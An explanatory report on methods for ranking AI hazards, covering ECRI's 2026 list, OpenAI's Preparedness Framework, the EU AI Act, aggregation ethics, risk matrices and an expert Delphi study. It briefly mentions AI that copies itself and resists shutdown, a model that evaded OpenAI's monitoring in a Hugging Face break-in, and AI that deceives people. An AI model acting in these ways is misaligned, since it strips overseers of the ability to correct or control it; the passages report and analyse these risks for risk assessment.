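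For 2026 ECRI put a narrower entry first, the misuse of AI chatbots in healthcare. General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are not regulated as medical devices or validated for medical use, but patients and staff consult them. One chatbot wrongly told ECRI's testers that they could place the return electrode for electrosurgery, which uses electric current to cut tissue, over a patient's shoulder blade, which risks burning the patient. ECRI also expects higher costs and the closure of hospitals and clinics to lead more patients to use chatbots. *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026*, from the Betsy Lehman Center, a Massachusetts patient-safety agency, reports that the testers deliberately left out products built for health, such as ChatGPT Health.

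Several of the six factors support ranking chatbots high. They have enormous breadth, their mistakes are insidious because the answers sound expert, and users can reduce the risk by checking with a professional. There is much less evidence on frequency. ECRI's public case relies on the number of users and on bad answers in tests, and includes no count of injured patients. In August 2026, months after publishing the ranking, ECRI (2026) expanded its problem-reporting network to cover AI errors and called for more data on them. By 18 November it had begun to receive reports, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026). The first place for 2026 was therefore a judgement about where to direct attention, and can't be used as evidence that chatbots injured more patients than, say, misconnected tubes did.

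ECRI does not appear to have published its 2027 list by early December 2026. It held its webcast on the 2025 list in early December but the one on the 2026 list on 28 January, so the 2027 list could come out in January. ECRI warns that most hazards it drops from the list still exist and that it dropped them because it judged others to need more attention, so a missing entry will not mean that the danger has passed.

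### OpenAI's tests for severe harm

OpenAI has a different problem. Before releasing a model it has to decide which dangerous capabilities to test for, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains its rules for doing so. The company tracks a capability most closely if the risk passes all five of these tests:

1. Plausible: someone can trace a chain of causes from the capability to a severe harm.
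2. Measurable: testers can run evaluations whose results closely follow the danger.
3. Severe: at least one believable scenario ends in severe harm.
4. Net new: people could not have done the same thing, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021 and no advanced AI.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a workable way to prevent it after the event that sets it off.

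OpenAI counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Three areas met the criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

The areas that failed are more informative for someone making a ranking. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion because the risks of persuasion didn't fit the definition of severe harm, and it argued that many of them need solutions across society. It put nuclear weapons on a secondary list of research subjects, partly because nobody can study them fully without access to classified information. AI that can copy itself and resist shutdown went on the same list because OpenAI thought its account of how the harm would come about was not yet mature.

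Measurability is a suitable criterion for a company that needs a test result before it releases a model. But it depends on what testers can do, and a hazard can be dangerous even if they can't measure it. Requiring measurability in a ranking would remove the entries that the compiler has marked "unknown". OpenAI's secondary list is a sensible remedy, and a compiler could copy it by listing the unmeasured hazards separately.

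OpenAI's framework also handles the starting-point problem in two ways. Its "net new" test compares a model with the tools of 2021, so the model doesn't count as less dangerous each time a competitor releases something similar. Elsewhere, the framework treats a competitor's release as part of the starting point by allowing OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous system without comparable protection. The conditions include that OpenAI must announce the change, must not meaningfully raise the overall risk and must stay more protective than the competitor.

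These tests date from April 2025 and may not last much longer. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. But in August it announced a rewrite, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI had concluded that its Astra model might have reached the framework's "Critical" level for cyberattacks. It had also failed to monitor the model behind the Hugging Face break-in, because it had underestimated what that model could do. OpenAI already had the right category, cyberattacks, on its list, but that didn't keep it from misjudging how close the danger was.

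OpenAI produces a different list of dangers for its own models when legislators set the criteria. It wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets new legal requirements in California and the EU. That document has headings for harmful manipulation and loss of control.

### The EU's criteria for high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties on companies that make or use "high-risk" AI systems. An annex lists the uses that count, in eight areas such as education, employment, policing and access to essential services. Under Article 7, the European Commission can add a use only if it falls within one of these areas and poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as the risk from uses already on the list.

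The Commission must consider eleven matters when judging that risk. Several also appear among the nine criteria above: how widely people use the system or are likely to, how intense the harm could be, how many people it could affect, and whether anyone can correct the outcome. The others include the system's purpose, the data it processes, how far it acts without a human able to overrule it, any harm it has already done, its benefits, and whether existing EU law prevents the harm or gives victims a remedy.

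The two remaining criteria are whether people can realistically opt out of the result, and whether they are vulnerable or much less powerful than the organisation using the system. Neither ECRI nor OpenAI has an equivalent. A job applicant whom a screening program rejects, for example, can't choose another program and may never learn why it rejected them. These criteria are useful for any ranking that counts harm to rights. They can mislead a compiler who counts only injuries and money, because being powerless makes a person easier to harm but doesn't show that anyone has harmed them.

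The Act's reversibility criterion can hardly ever count in a system's favour. Only damage to health, safety or fundamental rights can put a use on the list, and the Commission may not treat an outcome that causes such damage as easily reversible.

Medical advice from a general chatbot shows how much the three sets of criteria differ. ECRI ranks it first. It would probably not meet OpenAI's criteria, because the harm reaches patients one at a time and doctors can often correct it. The EU's list covers systems intended for sorting emergency patients, but a general chatbot isn't intended for that. ECRI is worried because people use these chatbots for medical purposes anyway. A program that unfairly rejects job applicants is high-risk in the EU but is on neither of the other lists.

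### One grave harm or millions of small ones

Suppose AI-written junk messages waste five minutes a year for each of ten million people. The total is about 95 years, longer than most lifetimes. A ranking based only on total time lost would therefore put the junk messages above a faulty device that killed one person. Many people find that absurd, and philosophers have argued for decades about whether they are right.

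The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives the best-known argument against adding up harms across people in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In his example, a technician trapped in a television transmitter room is receiving painful electric shocks, and rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon holds that the rescuers should free him however many people are watching, because no single viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as his. No one suffers the sum of the viewers' disappointments, just as no one experiences the 95 lost years.

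Alastair Norcross replies in *Comparing Harms* (1997) that people routinely accept such trades. A lower speed limit would save lives, yet most of us think it permissible to keep the higher one for convenience, a small benefit spread over millions of people. Someone who refuses to add up small harms would have to condemn much ordinary policy. A compiler might add that a list that ignores total harm can be skewed by whichever single tragedy got the most coverage.

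Alex Voorhoeve defends a position in between in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014). Smaller harms count against a larger one only if each is serious enough by comparison, and enough of these can outweigh it. On this view, many lost limbs could outweigh a death, but no number of wasted minutes could. It is hard to say where the line falls, and any exact line will look arbitrary to someone whose harm is just below it.

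The dispute matters less for AI rankings than it seems to, because most of the "small harms to millions" on these lists are small chances of grave harm. Of the 40 million people who consult ChatGPT about their health each day, nearly all are unharmed, but a few may be seriously harmed. Those few have complaints as strong as anyone's, even if nobody can identify them in advance, so Scanlon's objection to adding up trivial losses is no reason to rank the harm to them low.

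When the harms really are small, the compiler has to decide whether enough of them can outweigh one severe harm. OpenAI's threshold requires thousands of victims or enormous economic losses, so a single death can't qualify, although the company says its other safety work covers lesser harms. ECRI can list a hazard for its severity alone. The Commission has to consider both how intense a harm is and how many people it affects, but has no rule for weighing one against the other. A fair approach is to leave out harms below a stated level, add up the rest, and print the worst likely harm to one person next to the total. Readers who agree with Scanlon that small harms can't add up to outweigh a severe one can then reorder the list by the worst harm.

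### Catastrophes that have never happened

A similar dispute is whether a one-year list should include disasters with no precedent, such as an AI system helping terrorists start a pandemic. The case for including them is that their expected harm can be large even when they are unlikely. A 1 in 10,000 chance of an event that kills ten million people amounts to 1,000 expected deaths, more than for many hazards that happen every week. Leaving such an event off the list treats its chance as zero, which is also an estimate. OpenAI makes the related point that new kinds of risk may call for substantial safeguards before anyone has suffered the harm.

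The best argument against ranking by expected deaths is that nobody knows the probability of a rare catastrophe. If an event that would kill 10 million people has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, the expected deaths are 1,000. If the true chance is 1 in 10 million, the expected deaths fall to one, and the entry drops from near the top of the list to near the bottom. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that forecasters of human extinction from AI have neither comparable past events nor a tested theory to work from, so their numbers express only intuition. Anyone who ranks by such numbers can put any scenario first if its imagined death toll is high enough.

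People who want to include catastrophes can reply that forecasters have also underestimated dangers that had no track record. Few people compiling a list in January 2026 would have included anything like that summer's Hugging Face break-in. But that event was far short of a catastrophe, so it is better evidence for listing escapes and break-ins than for any particular probability of mass death.

The objection to invented numbers seems strong enough to keep most catastrophes out of a ranking by harm done in the year. OpenAI's plausibility test, with a deadline added, gives a workable rule for exceptions. The compiler should include a catastrophe if someone can describe each step from systems that exist now, or that a company will probably release soon, to the harm before 31 December. The compiler should give its likelihood as a range and show where it would rank at each end. The remaining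 catastrophes belong on a separate list of later dangers.

### Matching the criteria to the question

The table shows how each criterion applies to the three meanings of "matter most". It includes ECRI's public profile criterion because compilers are most likely to count that one the wrong way.

| Criterion | Harm done in the year | Later danger | Value of a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Harm to each victim this year | Size of the later disaster | Size of the harm that people could avoid |
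| Likelihood | Chance or number of cases by December | How far the year's events raise the chance | Chance of the harm if nobody gives a warning |
| Number exposed | Everyone exposed this year | Everyone a disaster could reach | Only those who don't yet know and could act |
| Reversibility | Part of severity | Very important, since nobody can correct a permanent disaster | Raises the value of warning early |
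| Ease of carrying out | Clue to likelihood | Important when a difficult attack becomes easier | Little use alone |
| Gain to the wrongdoer | Clue to likelihood | Weak clue, as the worst attackers may not want money | Little use alone |
| Difficulty of prevention | Moves an entry up | Moves an entry up | Moves an entry down |
| Speed of onset | Only harm that arrives by December counts | Slow harms count fully | Moves an entry up if there is still time to act |
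| What AI adds | Subtract harm that would have happened anyway | Subtract danger that other technology would have created anyway | Minor, since good advice can stop a scam whoever made the voice |
| Public profile | Leave out | Leave out | Usually moves an entry down, because people already know |

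## Turning scores into an order

After scoring every entry on every criterion, a compiler still has to combine the scores into a single list. The rule they choose can change the order even when nobody disputes the scores. Researchers at University College London (UCL) had to choose such a rule when they ranked AI crimes, and they published enough detail to show how it worked.

### The London workshop on AI crime

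Caldwell, Andrews and colleagues held a two-day workshop in February 2019 to identify crimes that AI could assist over the next 15 years (*AI-enabled future crime*, 2020). The 31 delegates were 14 academics, 10 people from the police, defence and government, and 7 from private companies. The organisers brought a list of possible crimes drawn from research, news reports and fiction, and the delegates could add their own.

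Working in groups of four to six, the delegates rated each crime on four dimensions:

- harm to victims or to society;
- criminal profit, which covered any criminal aim, such as terror or a ruined reputation, as well as money;
- achievability, or how feasible the crime would be;
- defeatability, or how hard it would be to prevent, detect or make unprofitable.

The name "defeatability" is confusing, because a high score means the crime is hard to defeat. Delegates rated the dimensions separately and judged harm as if the crime had succeeded. Otherwise an unlikely crime would have lost points twice, once for achievability and again for harm.

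Delegates rated the crimes by writing each one on a sticky note and placing it on a grid of 16 squares, with one grid for each dimension. The squares formed seven columns with heights of 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1, running from least worrying on the left to most worrying on the right. This layout makes people pick out the extremes and saves them from arguing over the middle. It also makes every score relative, because a full grid has exactly one crime in the far right column, whether all sixteen are terrible or trivial.

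The researchers scored the columns from −3 to +3, merged crimes that were nearly the same, and averaged the groups' scores. They then standardised each dimension, rescaling its scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. Without this step, a dimension on which the groups disagreed would have counted for less, because averaging conflicting scores pulls them towards the middle.

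Finally, they gave each crime a combined score:

min[achievability + defeatability, harm + profit].

The first sum represents how likely criminals are to succeed, and the second represents the impact if they do. "Min" means taking the lower of the two, so a crime ranks near the top only if both sums are high. The researchers grouped the results into eight levels to avoid implying more precision than they had, and they advise treating crimes on the same level as equally worrying.

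Audio and video impersonation ranked highest. The other five crimes of high concern were driverless vehicles used as weapons, tailored phishing (fraudulent messages written to suit each victim), disruption of AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail and AI-written fake news. The table shows how some of the crimes got their rankings.

| Crime | Concern | What raised it | What held it back |
|---|---|---|---|
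| Audio and video impersonation | High | High scores on all four dimensions | Profit was the lowest of the four |
| Driverless vehicles as weapons | High | Harmful and achievable | Existing barriers would stop many attacks |
| Tailored phishing | High | Profitable, achievable and hard to stop | Harm only slightly above average |
| Manipulating financial markets | Medium | Harmful and profitable | Very hard to carry out |
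| Selling fake "AI" products | Medium | Very easy, with large possible profits | Buyers can learn to check |
| Burglar robots | Low | Fairly achievable | Small profits, and a letterbox cage stops them |
| Forging art or music | Low | Nothing much | Little harm and unlikely to succeed |

The delegates also rated AI-assisted stalking as a low concern. They knew how badly it could hurt a victim, but gave it a low harm score because it targets one person at a time. Someone who gives more weight to severe harm to one person would have ranked it higher using the same facts.

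None of the four dimensions measures how much AI adds to a crime. In *AI enabled future crime*, a blog post about the workshop, Greatrix (2020) mentions that criminals in Mexico had already made video calls in which actors posed as relatives. So the delegates could be right about how dangerous impersonation is without showing how much of that danger comes from AI.

Caldwell and colleagues were unsure how to weight the four dimensions, and they describe their method as only broadly indicative. The crimes were hard to compare because they varied a lot in scale and specificity, and "profit" meant something different for a terrorist than for an embezzler. Current events also influenced the discussion, including worries about disinformation and election interference. During the workshop, news broke of a text generator that its creators thought might be too dangerous to release, and the researchers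 cite it as support for the high achievability score of fake news. They accept that some of these concerns may prove temporary or parochial.

Even the number of crimes is unclear. The paper says the delegates rated 18 crimes but describes 20, and UCL's press release, *'Deepfakes' ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020), also says 20. The researchers may have split some categories when they wrote up the results, but they don't explain the difference.

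### Adding scores or taking the lower one

Four invented crimes show how much the ranking depends on the rule for combining scores. Their scores are standardised like the workshop's, so 0 is average.

| Crime | Harm | Profit | Achievability | Defeatability | Minimum rule | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| B | 2.0 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 2.5 |
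| C | −1.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | −1.5 | 1.0 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

For B, harm plus profit is 3.5 and achievability plus defeatability is −1.0, so B scores −1.0 under the minimum rule. The minimum rule ranks the crimes A, D, B, C, while the plain sum ranks them A, B, D, C.

B and D change places because a sum lets a high score make up for a low one. B would be disastrous but is very hard to carry out. In the plain sum, its 3.5 for impact more than offsets its −1.0 for feasibility. The minimum rule ranks B by its feasibility alone. D scores 1.0 on both, so the minimum rule places it above B.

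Each rule has a weakness. Under the minimum rule, B would stay at −1.0 even if its harm score rose from 2 to 20, so a rare catastrophe can't move up the list however bad it is. Under the plain sum, high scores can make up for low harm. If C scored 3 for both achievability and defeatability, its total would be 4.5, and it would rank first despite doing less harm than the average crime.

The minimum rule also applies only between the two pairs, and the researchers still add the scores within each pair. Large-scale blackmail scored fairly low for achievability, but it is hard to stop because victims are reluctant to come forward, and its high score for that helped make up the difference. Someone could reasonably object that a crime nobody can carry out doesn't become more likely because it would be hard to prevent.

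A *weighted sum* multiplies each score by a number that reflects its importance before adding them up. Giving harm a weight of 2 and the other dimensions a weight of 1 would raise B's total from 2.5 to 4.5 and A's from 3.5 to 4.5, leaving them tied. It is hard to say why harm should count twice as much as achievability rather than three times as much.

Compilers can sometimes derive weights from past data, but those weights can reproduce the data's biases. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) describes a 2018 scheme in which Austria's employment service scored people's chances of finding work. The developers derived the weights from historical statistics, in which women had done worse, so women got lower scores. Weights fitted to AI incident databases would similarly favour whatever reporters had covered most.

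### Multiplying scores

Multiplying standardised scores doesn't work, although it seems more natural than adding them because expected harm is likelihood times severity. Two negative scores multiply to a positive one, so a fifth crime with −2 for impact and −2 for feasibility would get 4, beating A's 1.5 × 2.0 = 3, despite being both harmless and nearly impossible.

Engineers who multiply scores therefore use scales that start at 1. In one common method, they rate how severe a fault is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the three ratings to get a "risk priority number". Krisper objects that such ratings are *ordinal*, meaning they put things in order without measuring the distance between them. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but it may not be twice as bad. In the staircase example, a broken hip was 100 times as bad as bruises. On a scale from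 1 to 5, its rating can be at most five times as high, so multiplying the ratings will understate the severity of a broken hip.

Krisper also asks whether a hazard is less severe because somebody can detect it. The objection is slightly unfair, since a fault that an inspector catches in time may hurt nobody. But the compiler has to know that somebody will look for the fault and act on it before scoring the hazard lower for being detectable.

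Some methods add an exception so that a severe hazard isn't ranked low just because its product is low. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* classes a product of 3 to 9 as low risk, but it places any hazard with a severity score of 7 or more in at least the "increased" risk class, three classes up from the bottom. Without the exception, a hazard with a severity of 8 and a score of 1 on the other factor would count as low risk. The exception is sensible, but the need for it suggests that multiplication alone didn't give the engineers the order they wanted.

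These objections don't apply to multiplying real quantities, such as a probability and a number of injuries. Someone compiling a ranking who can estimate both, even roughly, should multiply the estimates instead of using ratings.

### Why risk grids can reverse the order

Many organisations use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. They divide each axis into bands, give each cell a score or a colour, and put each hazard in the cell that matches its likelihood and severity. Red usually means high priority and green means low.

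*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that a grid can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating. Suppose the grid has a likelihood axis from 0% to 100% and a loss axis from 0 to 100, each split into five equal bands. The person compiling the ranking scores each of two hazards by multiplying its likelihood band number by its loss band number.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Loss | Grid score | Expected loss |
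|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 19% | 90 | 1 × 5 = 5 | 17.1 |
| Q | 21% | 41 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 8.6 |

Q gets the higher score although its expected loss is half of P's. Their likelihoods differ by two percentage points but fall on opposite sides of the 20% boundary, so Q's likelihood band number is twice P's. Q's loss of 41 also falls just inside the third band. If the likelihood boundary were 22%, Q would score 1 × 3 = 3 and P would rank first.

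The direction of the numbering can also affect the order. Some organisations number the worst band 1 and rank the lowest product first. P would then score 5 × 1 = 5 and Q would score 4 × 3 = 12, which puts P first, as it should be. Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel looked at 30 oil-industry papers that used grids, in work summarised by the Society of Petroleum Engineers. Five numbered the bands this way and the other 25 did the opposite. They also found that small changes to the band boundaries could greatly change the ranking.

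Krisper retells an example from Cox and colleagues in which a ranking underrates frequent small harms. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both would arguably get the top frequency rating, so the ten-pound leak ranks higher because each spill is worse. But the one-ounce leak loses 840 ounces (52.5 pounds) a week, more than five times as much. Someone ranking AI technologies could similarly underrate a chatbot that gives slightly harmful advice thousands of times a day.

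Better boundaries can't remove the problem entirely. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains why. On a plot of likelihood against severity, the combinations with the same expected harm form a downward-sloping curve, since a less likely event must be worse to be equally risky. A grid's cells have horizontal and vertical edges, so these curves cut across them, and one cell can contain risks both larger and smaller than some in the next.

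To avoid the worst colouring errors, Cox required that every red risk be larger than every green one, that a small change not move a hazard straight from green to red, and that cells of equal risk share a colour as far as possible. Only one three-colour scheme for a 3 × 3 grid meets these conditions. It makes the lowest likelihood band and the lowest severity band green, the cell with the highest likelihood and severity red, and everything else yellow. An AI catastrophe in the lowest likelihood band would therefore be green however many people it might kill, so such a grid is a poor tool for deciding whether to worry about catastrophes.

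Grids do worst when likely hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare. Cox calls them "worse than useless" for some sets of this kind, because choosing at random would do better. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) describes Cox's simplest case, a grid with two bands on each axis. Suppose both axes run from 0 to 1 with a boundary at 0.5, and every hazard's likelihood is 0.75 minus its severity. Every hazard rated medium then has a lower expected harm than every hazard rated low. For example, a hazard with a severity of 0.6 has a likelihood of 0.15 and an expected harm of 0.09, but it is rated medium because its severity is in the high band. A hazard with a severity of 0.4 has a likelihood of 0.35 and an expected harm of 0.14, but it is rated low because both values are in the low band.

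Lists of AI dangers probably show the same pattern to some extent. Scams are common and mostly cost victims money, while an attack that blacks out a country would be rare and terrible. So people who compile these lists have more reason than most to be careful with grids.

### What grids are good for

Cox's examples prove that reversals can happen, but don't show how often they happen with real hazards. Vatanpour and colleagues tested a grid on 12 infections that patients in Canada could catch from donated blood. The more severe infections were much rarer, a pattern that should cause reversals. Yet the grid got the broad order right, since every risk it rated medium was larger than every risk it rated low. It was still crude, because the largest of the low risks was about 1,000 times the smallest.

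The researchers found a reversal only after they added invented data points generated from the trend in the real ones. They conclude that people should keep using grids to inform decisions but shouldn't decide by the grid alone. The test covered only twelve infections, and the researchers assigned the severity values by judgement, so the result is reassuring but not conclusive.

A practical defence of the grid is that compilers often lack the numbers to do better. Anyone who knows that P has a 19% chance of causing a loss of 90 can calculate the expected loss without a grid. Someone ranking emotional dependence on chatbots against stolen savings may have only a rough idea of how likely or how severe each harm is. *AI Harmonics* (2025) makes a similar argument for ordinal scales, because people with different perspectives may be able to rank psychological, financial and physical harms without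 being able to say how much worse one is than another. This argument supports using ordinal ratings, but it doesn't justify multiplying them.

Grids also give a group something definite to discuss. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It strongly recommends that leading AI companies use grids to compare risks and set priorities, but warns that the methods it reviews would not be enough to assess catastrophic risks from AI. Wolters Kluwer, however, argues that people who debate whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 should instead map how an accident could happen and check the controls that would prevent it. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel looked for published studies showing that grids improve decisions and found none.

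The most defensible approach is to use a grid to show the hazards and to work out their order separately. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) largely does this. It plots 95 risks on a 5 × 5 grid and names the most significant ones, but doesn't number them all in order. Its likelihood bands are under 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and over 25%, so each boundary is five times the one before. Bands like these can show both rare and fairly common events, which bands of equal width can't do well.

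When each band on both axes is five times the last, the compiler should add a hazard's band numbers instead of multiplying them. Moving up one band on either axis multiplies the risk by about five, so a hazard in likelihood band 2 and severity band 5 is roughly as risky as one in likelihood band 4 and severity band 3. Adding gives 7 for both, while multiplying gives 10 and 12. The sums are still rough, because the risks of two hazards in the same cell can differ by a factor of almost 25.

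The British bands would need changing for a yearly AI list. Nearly all familiar AI harms would fall in the band for likelihoods over 25%, so the axis should show the expected number of cases instead. The register also assesses malicious risks over two years and other risks over five, because malicious threats can change faster. Two risks at the same point on the grid can therefore have quite different chances of occurring in a given year, so a yearly list should assess every risk over one year.

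Labels that show how much the bands differ also help readers compare risks, and they are easy to add. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with 2,699 people in Britain, using bands in which each step was a fivefold increase. In the first, people who saw an ordinary grid compared risks no better than people who read a short paragraph. In the second, people who saw bands labelled 1 to 5 averaged 7.6 out of 18 on questions about comparing risks, while those who saw the labels 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 averaged 10.4.

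### Changing the weights to test the order

Whichever rule the compiler uses, they should find out how easily the order changes. The four invented crimes can show how. Give harm plus profit a weight of *w* and achievability plus defeatability the remaining weight, so that each crime scores

*w* × (harm + profit) + (1 − *w*) × (achievability + defeatability).

With *w* at 50%, B scores 0.5 × 3.5 + 0.5 × (−1.0) = 1.25. The next table gives the order for several weights.

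| Weight on harm and profit | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | A | C | D | B |
| 40% | A | D | C | B |
| 50% | A | B | D | C |
| 70% | B | A | D | C |

A always ranks first or second and D stays in the middle, but B moves from last to first as the weight rises. B overtakes D at a weight of about 44% and A at 60%. A compiler who published only the 50% row would hide how much B's second place depends on the weights. It would help readers to know that B is severe but hard to carry out, while C is easy but minor.

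For a real list with more criteria, the compiler can do the following in a spreadsheet:

1. Choose the main weights and write down the reasons before seeing the order. Someone who has already seen the list can be tempted to adjust the weights until a favourite entry comes first.
2. Halve and then double each weight in turn, and note the highest and lowest rank that each entry gets.
3. Change the scores as well, within the range over which the raters disagreed. If B's harm were 1.4 instead of 2.0, its plain sum would fall to 1.9 and it would drop below D.
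4. Try another reasonable rule, such as the minimum instead of the sum.
5. For any score marked "unknown", calculate the rank with a low value and with a high one.

Step 5 needs both values because a single assumption can determine the result. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), which proposes a method for judging the reliability of AI tests, gives every possible failure a likelihood of 1.0 until the test's developers show that they have reduced it. This encourages them to fix problems. In a ranking of dangers, the same assumption would push the least-studied entries towards the top.

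The compiler should vary the weights only as far as a reasonable person might. Almost any order will change if one criterion can take all the weight, and giving a criterion no weight means answering a different question. A ranking by expected harm doesn't need weights, so the compiler should vary the estimates instead. Krisper recommends giving each quantity a plausible range and having a computer draw thousands of values from those ranges. The compiler can then report how often each entry came first or in the top five.

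### When to publish tiers

A numbered list implies that the compiler can tell third place from fourth. The compiler should put neighbouring entries in the same tier, unranked within it, if they swap places whenever the weights change slightly or if the gap between their scores is smaller than the disagreement among the raters. The UCL researchers had good reason to use levels, because they had too few groups to analyse the differences between groups in detail.

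Tiers are also safer when the scores come from different scales. *Failure modes and effects analysis for clinical implementation of online adaptive radiotherapy* reviews hospital studies of what can go wrong in a type of cancer treatment. Some hospitals had scored risks from 1 to 10 and others from 1 to 5, so the reviewers sorted the risks into low, intermediate and high. They caution that "high" means high by each hospital's own standards. Merging several published lists of AI dangers creates the same problem, and averaging the ranks would hide it.

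The simplest way to set the boundaries between tiers is to look for large gaps between scores. If there are usable estimates, a better way is to state a threshold. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) gives the example of issuing a weather warning only if the chance of a gust above 90 km/h is at least 10%. A compiler could similarly reserve the top tier for hazards with at least a 10% chance of seriously injuring 1,000 people during the year. Readers would then know what the top tier meant and could check it afterwards. A hazard with an estimated chance of 9% would still fall just outside, so the compiler should mark borderline entries.

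Numbered ranks are reasonable when the entries share a unit, such as money lost or people injured, and their ranges barely overlap. Often only part of a list meets both conditions. In the invented example, the compiler could put A alone in the top tier, because it ranks first under both the minimum rule and the plain sum and never falls below second in the table of weights. D belongs in the middle tier. B and C don't fit any tier, because B's rank varies from first to fourth and C's from second to fourth. The compiler should list them separately, with the range of ranks for each and the reason for it.

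## Asking experts to rank the risks

When nobody has counted the harm a technology causes, compilers of rankings usually ask experts to score it. Meetings are a poor way to do this, because people tend to agree with a senior colleague who speaks first, and few like to back down in front of others. The *Delphi method* avoids these problems by keeping the experts apart. Organisers send everyone the same questionnaire, collect the answers and the reasons for them, and send back an anonymous summary. The experts read the summary and answer again.

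Some experts disagree only because they understood a question differently, and reading each other's comments can clear that up. When they disagree about the facts or the future, the organisers should report the disagreement instead of pressing for consensus. Delphi studies take months, and some participants drop out. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a review that found 13 Delphi studies from 2014 to 2024 on the future of AI in areas such as healthcare and manufacturing.

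### How 272 experts scored 24 risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, used the method to compare AI risks in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and asked them about the 24 kinds of risk in the MIT AI Risk Repository. The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts finished all of them. Between rounds, the experts saw charts of everyone's answers, the written comments and an AI-generated summary of those comments. The survey form carried over each person's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged.

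Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of severity according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The scale covered ten areas of harm, and the table shows two of them.

| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
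| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion |

The other eight areas include privacy, civil rights and democratic norms, where a "catastrophic" outcome would be something like the collapse of democracy worldwide.

Experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new safeguards against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

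The researchers turned each spread of points into a mean severity. An expert who gives 5 points to negligible, 10 to minor, 35 to substantial, 30 to severe and 20 to catastrophic has a mean of

0.05 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.35 × 3 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.20 × 5 = 3.5.

The same expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. The study's main results for each risk are the averages of these two numbers across all the experts who rated it.

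### Five risks almost level

These five risks had the highest mean severity under business as usual. The 95% intervals in brackets show roughly how far each mean might move with a different sample of similar experts.

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Experts in this area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 120 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 68 |
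| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 84 |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 80 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 71 |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that can deceive people, design weapons or copy themselves, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or the system's own aims. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers deliberate attacks using AI. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between companies or countries that leads them to release unsafe systems. "Power centralisation" means AI concentrating wealth and control in a few hands, and "false information" means AI spreading unintended errors.

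Only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth on a five-point scale. Suppose the individual experts' means for false information typically lay 0.6 points from the average, an invented but modest figure. With 71 experts, the standard error of the average would be 0.6 ÷ √71, or about 0.07, which is more than the whole gap. The group of experts also varied by risk, so part of any difference could come from a more pessimistic group rating one of the risks. These means therefore don't justify calling dangerous capabilities "the number one AI risk".

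Forecasts with the same mean can also differ in important ways. Suppose a second expert gives no points to negligible, 5 to minor, 50 to substantial, 35 to severe and 10 to catastrophic. The mean is again 3.5, but the chance of catastrophe is half the first expert's. Each level above minor starts at a financial loss at least 100 times that of the level below, yet every step up adds the same amount to the score used to calculate the mean. If a catastrophe costs $100 billion, the expected loss from catastrophes is $20 billion under the first expert's forecast and $10 billion under the second's. Severe outcomes add at most about $3 billion to either.

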